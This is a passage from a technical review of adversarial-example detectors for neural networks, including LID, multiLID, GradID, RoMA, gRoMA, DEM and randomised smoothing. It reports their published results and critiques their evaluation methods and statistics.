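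Ma and colleagues also trained a detector on the fast gradient method alone and tested it on the other four attacks on CIFAR-10. The AUC was 82.3% for BIM-a, 91.6% for BIM-b, 89.9% for the saliency-map attack and 93.3% for the optimisation attack. Except for BIM-a, these figures are 6 to 8 points lower than those of detectors trained on the attack in question. They are still better than those of the older measures. The dropout measure's AUC against BIM-b was only 2.7%, because BIM-b pushes images so far past the boundary that the network's answers vary less under dropout than they do for genuine images. A detector that looks for high uncertainty therefore ranks the images in almost exactly the wrong order. However, Ma and colleagues rescaled the test attacks' data to fit the training data, and an operator who meets a new attack for the first time may have too few examples to do this.

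Ma and colleagues wrote that their main goal was to characterise adversarial examples, and that a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. They ran the attacks with default settings rather than searching for the strongest version, and left variations in settings such as attack confidence for future work.

### More confident attacks

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) raised the confidence setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack (how far the wrong label's logit must exceed the others) from 0 to 40. They used the classifiers that Ma and colleagues had published and 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. Their attacker did not know about the detector.

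They first trained a separate detector for each confidence setting. This gives the detector an advantage it would not have in real use, because an operator would not know the attacker's setting. They then trained one detector on a mixture of all five settings. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each detector caught.

| Confidence setting | CIFAR-10, trained on the same setting | CIFAR-10, trained on the mixture | MNIST, trained on the same setting | MNIST, trained on the mixture |
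|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 54% | 45% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% | 31% | 32% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% | 49% | 39% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of the least confident attacks but only about 40% of the most confident ones. When the wrong label's logit is 20 higher than any other, the network's confidence in that label is above 99.9999%, so the softmax output for a confident attack looks much like the output for an ordinary image.

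Lu and colleagues were surprised that training on the mixture weakened the detector, because they had expected more varied data to strengthen it. Nearly all the decline was at low confidence, where detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% to 45%. At confidence settings of 20 and above, training on the mixture made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Logistic regression may be part of the problem, because it gives each layer one fixed weight, and the best weights for low-confidence attacks may be wrong for high-confidence ones.

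The detector also missed many images produced by the elastic-net attack. On CIFAR-10 at a confidence setting of 0, it caught 43% or 65% of them, depending on how the attack chose among its successful candidates.

These detection rates have two weaknesses as evidence. Lu and colleagues give no false alarm rates, so a lower threshold might have caught many more attacks without raising too many false alarms. And on MNIST, their AUC for the optimisation attack was 89% even at the lowest confidence, compared with 99% in the original tests. The reason for this gap is unclear, since both groups used Carlini and Wagner's own code.

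### Transferred attacks

Lu and colleagues also tested the detector against adversarial images transferred from another network. On CIFAR-10, it caught between 1% and 23% of them, depending on the attack and its confidence.

The target network still labelled between 69% and 96% of the images correctly, however, and missing those does the operator little harm. A fairer measure, which can be calculated from the published percentages, is the share of images fooling the network that the detector caught. At the highest confidence setting, one version of the elastic-net attack fooled the CIFAR-10 network with 30.7% of its images, and 19.4% of all the images both fooled the network and passed the detector. The detector therefore caught a little over a third of the images that fooled the network. For the optimisation attack at the lowest confidence, under 4% of images fooled the network, and the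 detector caught practically none of them.

The MNIST results are more worrying. At the highest confidence setting, the same version of the elastic-net attack fooled the target network with 98% of its images, and the detector caught only 31%. About two thirds of all the images fooled the network without being flagged.

### An independent retest

The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* reports a retest of eight detectors, including the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, on newly trained classifiers. The attackers did not know about the detectors. Unlike the 2018 papers, the review gives both the share of adversarial inputs detected (recall) and the false alarm rate.

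Across 19 attack settings on MNIST, the LID detector caught an average of 76% of adversarial digits, with a false alarm rate of 1.2%. It caught between 57% and nearly 100%, depending on the attack. Two other detectors had slightly higher detection rates and slightly lower false alarm rates. One of them, MagNet, learns to reconstruct genuine images and flags those it reconstructs badly. It caught 79% of the adversarial digits, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. Feinman and colleagues' combined detector caught 53%, so LID again outperformed the older measures.

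The retest also shows how much the size of the change matters within a single attack. For the fast gradient method on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Change to each pixel value | Adversarial recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 53% | 3.8% |
| 0.06 | 81% | 1.4% |
| 0.13 | 94% | 0.1% |

One would expect this if the detector measures how far an image has moved from genuine ones. The detector missed almost half of the images altered by 0.03 per value, a change that can be hard for a person to see.

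The review identifies other weaknesses. On datasets other than MNIST, the detector had high false alarm rates when trained on some attacks, such as PGD and the optimisation attack. It also performed poorly on a dataset of larger photographs with 200 labels. On three of the four datasets, it caught only around 60% of the images produced by HopSkipJump, an attack that needs to see only the network's labels and moves images right up to the boundary between two labels.

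### The original detector-aware test

Ma and colleagues did test their detector against an attacker who knew about it. They changed the goal of the optimisation attack so that it also tried to lower the LID estimate of the adversarial input $x'$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \alpha \left( \ell(x') + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x')) \right)$$

The term $\ell(x')$ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label, and $\ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))$ is small when the LID estimate is low. The constant $\alpha$ weights these two goals against keeping the change small, and the attack searched for the best value between 0.001 and a million. On 1,000 images from each dataset, the attack failed every time against the full detector. Against a simpler detector that used only the layer just before the softmax, it failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 and 97.2% of SVHN.

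These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The attack lowered the LID estimate only in the layer before the softmax, although the full detector used every layer. The attack also relied on gradients of the LID estimate, which are hard to use because an input's nearest neighbours can switch abruptly as the input changes. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues warn that this can mislead an attacker's search, so it may fail even when suitable adversarial inputs exist. Lu and colleagues note that, later in 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that high-confidence adversarial inputs could get past the same detector.

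### multiLID

The LID estimate compresses the distances to $k$ neighbours into one number. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, argue that this throws away useful information. Their detector, multiLID, keeps the logarithms separate instead of averaging them. With $r_i$ for the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour, each layer contributes $k$ numbers:

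$$\mathrm{multiLID}(x)_i = -\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

Here are two inputs with four neighbours each that have exactly the same LID estimate:

| Neighbour distances | multiLID | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.693, 0.357, 0.105, 0 | 3.46 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 1.0 | 0.511, 0.357, 0.288, 0 | 3.46 |

The original detector cannot tell these inputs apart at this layer, but a detector that uses all four numbers can. In a sample of CIFAR-10 images, Lorenz and colleagues found that the numbers for the closest neighbours were clearly higher for genuine images than for images altered with the fast gradient method, which means that genuine images tended to have a few unusually close neighbours.

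They also used only selected ReLU layers. For CIFAR-10 they used 13, which gives 260 numbers per image with 20 neighbours. They then replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. A random forest can learn rules such as "suspicious if this number is high while that one is low", which logistic regression can't express with its single weighted sum.

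Lorenz and colleagues tested multiLID on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images with 100 labels) and ImageNet. They used six attacks: the fast gradient method, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label by repeatedly treating the boundary as flat. multiLID reached an AUC of 100% for every attack on every dataset. The original LID detector, using the same layers, had these AUCs:

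| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 99.5% | 100% | 89.1% |
| BIM | 96.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| PGD | 99.1% | 98.0% | 100% |
| AutoAttack | 96.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 94.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91.2% | 56.3% | 62.0% |

Against the two attacks that make the smallest changes, the original detector was not much better than guessing on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

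Most of the improvement came from keeping the logarithms separate. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, with logistic regression and a different choice of layers, this change alone raised the AUC from 74–90% to 98.7–100%. The random forest added only a little.

The perfect scores may overstate the detector's accuracy. The test sets had only 400 images per attack, and a detector that makes no mistakes on 400 images could still have an error rate of up to about 0.75%. The detector may also have picked up an accidental difference in how the experiment prepared genuine and adversarial images, since it went from near guessing to perfection on the hardest attacks. An independent repeat of the experiment would help to settle this.

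Lorenz and colleagues trained and tested each detector on a single attack with the same settings, and wrote that "we do not claim to have solved the actual problem". They also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on another, and accuracy varied widely. On ImageNet, a detector trained on PGD was right 98% of the time against BIM, which is nearly the same attack. A detector trained on the fast gradient method was right 50.5% of the time against Carlini and Wagner's attack, about the same as guessing. A detector trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack had an AUC of 100% against PGD but was right only 53% of the time, because it ranked every adversarial image above every genuine one but its threshold was wrong for the new attack.

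### Speech and vision-language models

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* applies the 2018 design to WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two models that turn speech into representations for tasks such as transcription. A logistic regression uses 12 LID estimates per recording, one from each of the model's main layers, to separate PGD attacks from equally loud harmless noise.

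The detector's AUC was 100% when the attack was as loud as the speech. It was between 78% and 98%, depending on the model and the attacker's goal, when the attack's amplitude was a hundredth of the speech's. Attacks that quiet hardly ever ruined the transcription, so missing them matters less. At a tenth of the speech's amplitude, one attack on WavLM still succeeded on 28% of recordings, and a detector set to catch 95% of that attack's inputs would also have flagged 20% of the recordings with harmless noise.

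Some findings for speech differ from those for images. In the original tests, random noise had almost no effect on LID in the final layers. In speech, background chatter as loud as the speaker raised the average LID in wav2vec 2.0 by 7.5, while one of the attacks raised it by only 6.2. A high LID alone therefore does not indicate an attack on these models, and the detector has to rely on the pattern across layers. The clearest differences were also in the early layers rather than the late ones. The paper describes taking an attacked recording's neighbours from other recordings with the same kind of attack, which an operator who encounters a single attack would not have.

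Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used per-layer LID estimates and logistic regression to detect attacks on models that process images and text together. For a version of CLIP, which handles images and text in separate networks, the AUC was above 99% on five image datasets. ALBEF also has a part that merges the two, and attacks aimed at this part were harder to detect. For these attacks on ImageNet, the AUC was 79%, and a threshold that caught 95% of them would also have flagged 68% of genuine inputs.

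The LID estimates for CLIP used the 100 nearest neighbours in a batch of 128, so they were hardly local. The average distance to the ten nearest neighbours, a much simpler measure, did about as well on this model. This fits the idea that LID detectors mostly measure how isolated an input is. However, for attacks on ALBEF's merged representation on ImageNet, LID did clearly better than the average distance (79% against 52%), and the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than LID (81%).

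Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to lower the LID estimate while fooling the model. These attackers had to practise on a different batch of genuine images from the one the detector used. The researchers conclude that the detector remains robust, though their results vary a great deal. In a test that matched photographs with captions, the AUC for one version of CLIP fell from 99% to 32%, which is worse than guessing. On another collection of photographs, it fell only to 84%. For attacks on ALBEF's merged representation, it rose from 74% to 90%, so trying to evade the detector made those attacks easier to detect.

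### GradID

*GradID* (December 2025) uses gradients instead of activations. For each input, the detector computes a gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each weight in the network's last layer. It then estimates the intrinsic dimension of a collection of these gradients. *GradID* hypothesizes that this dimension is lower for adversarial inputs because they sit in narrow, steep valleys of the loss, which would restrict the directions their gradients can take.

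A single gradient has no dimension of its own, so the detector starts with a reference set of gradients from genuine images (50 in one experiment). It adds the new input's gradient to the set and estimates the set's dimension again. It flags the input if the new estimate is below the 10th or above the 90th percentile for genuine images. Because this rule flags both unusually high and unusually low estimates, it does not depend on the hypothesis being right.

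The main tests used five attacks on CIFAR-10 and on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the adversarial recall.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 96.4% | 93.9% |
| PGD | 100% | 95.3% |
| BIM | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| DeepFool | 92.7% | 85.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 87.6% |

A smaller test on SVHN with PGD and AutoAttack gave an overall accuracy of 85.4%. The method can also classify whole batches. In a simulation with one honest participant and four who sent only adversarial images, it identified the attackers with more than 95% accuracy.

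However, the tests may have been much easier than real use, because computing the loss requires a label. The paper defines the gradient using the correct label, for adversarial images too. With $\phi(x)$ for the activations that enter the last layer and $y$ for the label, the gradient for the weights $W_j$ that produce the logit of label $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j} = \left(F(x)_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y]\right)\phi(x)$$

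where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the network gives a genuine image's correct label a confidence of 99%, the factor in brackets is −0.01 for that label. If an attack has pushed the correct label's confidence down to 1%, the factor is −0.99, so that part of the gradient is about 99 times as large for similar activations. A detector that receives the correct label can hardly fail to notice this, but anyone who had the correct label could simply compare it with the network's answer. An operator could use the network's own label instead. A confidently misclassified input would then have a small gradient, much like a genuine one.

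The false alarm rate is another problem. By definition, about 20% of genuine images fall outside the 10th to 90th percentile range, so the detector should flag about one in five of them. The tests also focused on attackers who did not know about the detector, and the paper leaves stronger attacks that take the detector into account for future work.

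## Judging an input by how stable its label is under random noise

Natan Levy, Guy Katz and their colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have built three tools that add random noise to an input and record how the network's outputs change, without needing access to its internals. RoMA estimates how often noise changes the label of a single input, and gRoMA averages these estimates over a class of inputs. DEM accepts or flags each input as it arrives, based on how stable its label is under noise. In its designers' tests, DEM caught about twice as many adversarial inputs as the LID detector.

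### RoMA

Levy and Katz wanted to estimate label-flip rates that are too small to count. RoMA therefore records how close each random draw comes to a wrong label, and extrapolates:

1. Draw random points (usually 1,000) in which no number differs from the original input by more than $\varepsilon$.
2. Run each point through the network and record the highest confidence score of any label other than the original one.
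3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the tails.
4. If they do not, apply a Box–Cox transformation and test again. If the scores fail again, stop without an answer.
5. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores, and read off how often a normal variable would exceed a chosen confidence $\delta$.

With $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, the estimate is

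$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta - \mu}{s}\right)$$

Levy and Katz set $\delta$ at 60%, so they estimate how often noise produces a wrong label with more than 60% confidence. For one CIFAR-10 image with noise of up to 0.04 per value, the confidence scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated rate of these errors is about 4%.

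The Box–Cox transformation replaces each score $x$ with $(x^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, or with $\ln x$ if $\lambda$ is zero. This stretches one end of the scale and compresses the other, and standard software finds the $\lambda$ that makes the distribution of scores as close to normal as possible. For another image, $\lambda$ was 0.534. The transformed scores had a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092, and the threshold of 0.6 became −0.45. That is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, which a normal variable exceeds about once in 10,000 draws.

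Most images need the transformation, since only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had normally distributed scores without it. With it, RoMA produced a result in 90% of cases at a noise size of 0.04, and in 82% of cases in an experiment that varied the noise size. Failures were more common when the noise was very small or very large.

Passing the Anderson–Darling test means only that the sample shows no clear departure from a normal distribution. It does not guarantee that the estimates are sound, although Levy and Katz write that it does. A sample of 1,000 contains almost no information about events rarer than one in 1,000. For example, Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is so close to normal that a test on 1,000 values will often miss the difference, but it exceeds six standard deviations about 400 times as often, roughly four times in ten million rather than once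 in a billion. RoMA's estimates are therefore much more trustworthy for probabilities around 1% than for probabilities around one in a billion.

### Checks against exact answers

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, Exact Count, that computes the exact share of a region's inputs for which a network breaks a given rule. It uses a formal verification tool to check whether the network breaks the rule for all, some or none of the inputs in the region. If the answer is some but not all, the algorithm cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way. It continues until the network breaks the rule for either all or none of the inputs in each piece, then adds up the sizes of the pieces where the rule is broken. The amount of computation grows so quickly with the size of the network that the method is feasible only for very small networks.

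Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with their own version of Exact Count. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six artificial networks, each with two or five inputs.

| Inputs to the network | Exact share of violations | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
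| 5 | 95.4% | 95.4% |

RoMA's estimates were all within one percentage point of the exact rates, though its estimate for the lowest rate in the table was about 9% too low in relative terms. It took about eight minutes per network, while the exact algorithm took between four minutes and an hour. But these violations were common enough to estimate by counting them in several thousand random draws, without extrapolation. The comparison therefore doesn't test the case RoMA was designed for, where violations are too rare to count.

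Exact Count did not finish on any of the five aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the comparison. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for regulating AI that builds on RoMA, nevertheless describes the agreement within 1% as a result for such networks. The comparison for these networks has only ranges from a faster, approximate method by Marzari and colleagues, each with at least 99% confidence. RoMA's five estimates, between 0.8% and 2.8%, all fall inside these ranges, but this is a weak check because the ranges are wide. For one network, RoMA's estimate was 0.82% and the range ran from 0.45% to 5.01%.

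The normal distribution fits text less well than images. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced single-letter typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA still estimated that the label survived 94.4% and 93.9% of typing errors, close to the 94.6% and 93.8% they found by trying every possible error. However, a flip rate near 6% is again high enough to measure by simple counting, so these results are little evidence of RoMA's accuracy for rare flips.

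### Averaging over a class

Levy and Katz found that the estimated rate depends heavily on the kind of object. On a CIFAR-10 network, noise of up to 0.04 produced a confident wrong label 2.9% of the time for cats and 0.6% of the time for trucks. They suggest that regulators could use such differences, for example by requiring more stability for stop signs than for parking signs.

gRoMA, which Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, introduced for this purpose, runs RoMA on a sample of correctly classified images from one class and averages the results. Its definition of a failure is stricter than a label flip: the network's confidence in the class must not change by more than a set amount, which was 0.07 in their test. With 100 images per class, the average scores on a CIFAR-10 network ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. All the airplane images showed a single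 model, the Airbus A320-200, so the airplane score may not hold for other aircraft.

An average over 100 images may differ from the average over the whole class. To limit this error, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent scores all lie between $a$ and $b$, the probability that their average is off by at least $t$ satisfies

$$P(\text{error} \ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

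Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz set $a$ and $b$ five standard deviations either side of the mean and calculated that the chance of an error of more than five percentage points was below 0.16% for every class.

The calculation isn't valid, because Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that every score must fall within, and a standard deviation estimated from 100 images does not provide them. The researchers justify their limits by assuming that the scores are normally distributed, but this is implausible. In the earlier RoMA experiment, airplane scores averaged 99.1% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Since no score can exceed 100%, most images must score almost 100% while a few score far lower, and a sample of 100 can easily contain too few of the low-scoring ones. The only certain limits are 0 and 100%. With those limits and 100 images, the inequality gives an upper bound of 1.21 on the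 probability of a five-point error, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. It would take about 1,060 images per class to guarantee a five-point margin with 99% confidence.

Even a valid five-point margin would be too wide to be much use. A score of 99.5% means a failure rate of 0.5%, but with a five-point error, the true rate could be 5.5%, eleven times as high.

### DEM

RoMA was meant for accidents, but DEM ("DNN Enable Monitor") uses the same kind of noise to detect deliberate attacks. For each input, DEM records the network's label, draws 1,000 random neighbours, and counts how many get the same label. If this number, called the hits, is above a threshold, DEM accepts the input. Otherwise, it flags the input for a person to examine. Because DEM only counts labels, it does not need the scores to be normally distributed.

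The noise size and the threshold both depend on the label the network assigns, so the settings for an input labelled "cat" differ from those for one labelled "truck". This makes sense given how much stability varies between classes.

Katz and colleagues describe an adversarial input as a kind of glitch. Most of the points around a correctly labeled genuine image should get the same label as the image, while the points around an adversarial image should often get a different label from it. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, had already seen this in a small experiment. They used Carlini and Wagner's attacks to alter an MNIST image of a zero so that a network labeled it as each of the other nine digits. They then drew 10,000 random points around each altered image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. For most of the altered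 images, the network labeled the majority of these points 0.

### Why counting labels can work, and when it stops working

An attack designed to make a small change tends to stop soon after it crosses the boundary between two labels, so random noise can easily carry the input back across. For example, the linear classifier used earlier to compare random noise with worst-case changes has 3,072 weights of size $m$, so an attacker who may change each number by up to 0.005 can move the weighted sum by up to $15.4m$. If a genuine image lies $13.8m$ from the boundary, the attacker can push it across, but only $1.5m$ beyond. Noise of up to $\varepsilon$ per number moves the sum by a random amount with standard deviation $32m\varepsilon$. The table gives the expected number of hits among 1,000 neighbours.

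| Noise size | Genuine image | Attack of up to 0.005 | Attack of up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 885 | 1,000 |
| 0.15 | 998 | 626 | 1,000 |

Noise of the same size as the attack doesn't separate adversarial images from genuine ones. The noise has to be many times larger, but not so large that it also changes the labels of genuine images. The last column shows how the method can fail. If an attacker makes the change twice as large, the adversarial image ends up further from the decision boundary than the genuine image was, so its label is the more stable of the two.

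Real networks are not linear, which may help a detector. In the linear model, at least half of an input's neighbours always keep its label, whereas Cao and Gong's adversarial digits mostly lost their label under noise. The wrong label must have covered only a small region around those digits. An attacker who changes such an input further might push it out the other side of the region instead of making its label more stable.

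Cao and Gong's own tests suggest that an attacker can often still succeed by pushing an input further past the decision boundary. They built a classifier that returns the most common label among an input's random neighbours. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks always succeeded against the ordinary network, but against this classifier they succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong then simply extended these attacks in the same direction past the boundary. On MNIST, the success rate rose to as much as 64% when the attacker doubled the change.

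The method also needs genuine images to lie well away from the boundary. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) reports that genuine images are often very close to a boundary in pixel distance, so closeness separates them poorly from adversarial ones. When distance was measured in the features that the network computes from the image, closeness identified every adversarial image in that study's test data. DEM has no access to those features, so it adds its noise to the pixels, where the separation is worse.

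### Calibrating DEM

To choose the noise size and threshold for each class, Katz and colleagues collected correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and attacked them with PGD. They used 80% of the images for calibration and the rest for evaluation. They tried 150 noise sizes, from 0.001 to 0.15, and at each size counted the hits among 1,000 neighbours of every image.

Their recall-oriented calibration tries every combination of noise size and threshold and keeps the one with the highest score

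$$w\,r_g + (1-w)\,r_a$$

where $r_g$ is the genuine recall, $r_a$ is the adversarial recall and $w$ is a weight that the user picks. Katz and colleagues set $w$ to 0.3 because they consider a miss more serious than a false alarm. With this weight, the algorithm will give up as much as 2.3 points of genuine recall to gain one point of adversarial recall. For example, it prefers a detector with 65% genuine and 92% adversarial recall (a score of 0.839) to one with 90% and 80% (0.83), although the first raises three and a half times as many false alarms.

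Katz and colleagues noticed that many inputs had a middling number of hits and could not be clearly classified. Their precision-oriented calibration therefore sets two thresholds. DEM accepts inputs with more hits than the upper threshold and marks those with fewer hits than the lower threshold as adversarial. It labels the rest "unknown", and only those go to a person.

The user states how precise the two definite answers must be. For each noise size, the algorithm starts with the upper threshold at 1,000 hits and lowers it for as long as enough of the accepted inputs are genuine. It then raises the lower threshold from 1 for as long as enough of the inputs marked as adversarial really are adversarial. This makes the unknown band as narrow as the required precision allows. Finally, the algorithm keeps the noise size with the best weighted recall. It computes the two precisions as

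$$p_g = \frac{r_g}{r_g + (1 - r_a)} \qquad p_a = \frac{r_a}{r_a + (1 - r_g)}$$

with both recalls measured at the threshold in question. Since these formulas assume equal numbers of genuine and adversarial inputs, what they really limit is the ratio between two rates. Demanding a $p_a$ of 80%, for instance, means that the false alarm rate may be at most a quarter of the adversarial recall.

Katz and colleagues set a precision target of 85% for accepted inputs and 80% for those marked as adversarial, and tested ten classes on two networks, ResNet and VGG-16. On the evaluation images, DEM met the target in 27 of the 40 cases. Some of the unknown bands were wide. DEM accepted only 41% of the genuine images that ResNet labelled as cats. The published precision implies that it marked about 21% of them as adversarial and left about 38% as unknown. For frogs, the unknown band almost disappeared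 because the hit counts of genuine and adversarial images hardly overlapped.

### DEM and LID compared

Katz and colleagues compared the recall-oriented version of DEM with the LID detector, using PGD attacks that changed each value by at most 0.005. They trained a separate LID detector for each class, which worked slightly better than a single one for all classes. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for ResNet and the second for VGG-16.

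| Class | Genuine recall, DEM | Genuine recall, LID | Adversarial recall, DEM | Adversarial recall, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63%, 76% | 81%, 88% | 92%, 86% | 54%, 30% |
| Automobile | 65%, 65% | 80%, 91% | 94%, 87% | 43%, 52% |
| Bird | 79%, 67% | 80%, 84% | 91%, 91% | 44%, 35% |
| Cat | 51%, 50% | 74%, 85% | 91%, 89% | 52%, 31% |
| Deer | 80%, 79% | 76%, 89% | 93%, 97% | 47%, 37% |
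| Dog | 56%, 60% | 74%, 87% | 91%, 92% | 44%, 30% |
| Frog | 99%, 91% | 76%, 84% | 99%, 97% | 54%, 34% |
| Horse | 65%, 74% | 84%, 88% | 88%, 87% | 44%, 38% |
| Ship | 88%, 91% | 79%, 92% | 96%, 92% | 57%, 56% |
| Truck | 86%, 80% | 83%, 87% | 95%, 95% | 45%, 44% |

DEM caught between 86% and 99% of the adversarial images, and LID between 30% and 57%. DEM also raised more false alarms in most classes. It flagged an average of 27% of genuine images on both networks, while LID flagged 21% on ResNet and 12.5% on VGG-16. DEM did best on frogs, where Katz and colleagues consider its results good enough for aerospace. It did worst on cats, where it flagged half of the genuine cat images.

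The two detectors worked at different false alarm rates, so the table alone doesn't show which is better. Katz and colleagues tuned DEM to favour adversarial recall but describe no such tuning for LID, and a lower threshold would have let LID catch more attacks. A rough correction is possible. As a detector's threshold falls, each extra false alarm usually brings fewer extra detections, so doubling the false alarm rate should at most double the adversarial recall. For airplanes on VGG-16, LID caught 30% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 12%. At 24% it should catch no more than 60%, and DEM caught 86% at that rate. By this reasoning, DEM still beats LID at an equal false alarm rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of class and network. The other six, which include cats on both networks, are undecided.

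The choice of attack is a more serious problem. A change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Attacks this small usually leave the input just past the boundary, where label counts work best. LID should do badly there, because LID detectors seem to measure how far an input has moved from genuine data. In the independent retest on CIFAR-10, LID caught far more fast-gradient attacks when the changes were larger. With changes larger than 0.005, LID would probably improve and DEM might get worse, so the ranking could reverse.

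Katz and colleagues also used the same attack at the same strength for calibration and evaluation, so DEM's noise sizes and thresholds were fitted to that attack. LID had the same advantage, so both sets of figures are optimistic for an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect. The attacker didn't know about either detector. An obvious strategy for an attacker who knows about DEM is to look for an input whose random neighbours also get the wrong label.

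DEM's false alarm rate would probably be higher in real use than in this test, because Katz and colleagues removed the images that the networks misclassified without any attack (about 12% for ResNet and 16% for VGG-16). Such images often lie near a decision boundary, so DEM would probably flag many of them, although an operator might welcome that, since their labels are wrong. Some of the test sets were also small, which makes the adversarial recall figures less precise. The 92% recall for ships on VGG-16 comes from 64 images, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 97%.

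### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can also support a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when one adds Gaussian noise to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c P\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

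This resembles Cao and Gong's majority vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote can't change within a certain distance of $x$. If $f$ returns the winning label with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same label to every input within the Euclidean distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With only two labels this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies get the winning label, $R$ is 0.58.

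The proof for two labels asks what the worst possible $f$ would look like. Suppose an attacker moves the input by $\delta$. The classifier must give the winning label to a share $p_A$ of the noise around the original input, but may otherwise be as unhelpful as possible around the new one. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Around the new input, this classifier returns the winning label with probability

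$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The vote stays the same as long as this probability is above one half, which holds when $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. No real classifier with the same $p_A$ can do worse. The result needs no assumptions about $f$, and nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about $f$.

In practice, $p_A$ has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and an ImageNet image 110 seconds. The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the number that DEM uses, it is about $2.5\sigma$ at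 this confidence, even if every copy gets the same label. A radius of $4\sigma$ requires more than 100,000 samples.

A large enough certified radius guarantees that an attack of limited size did not change $g$'s label, even if the attacker knew about the defence. Changes of up to 0.005 per value on a CIFAR-10 image have a Euclidean length of at most 0.28. If $g$ has a certified radius above 0.28 at the input it receives, the unaltered original must lie within that radius and get the same label. DEM's count gives no such guarantee, because the system still uses the label from the original network $f$. All 1,000 neighbours can agree with a label that $f$ gives to the attacked input but not to the original.

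The guarantee comes at a cost in accuracy. Ordinary networks handle heavy noise poorly, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on noisy images. Their results on ImageNet were:

| Certified radius | Images classified correctly and certified | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

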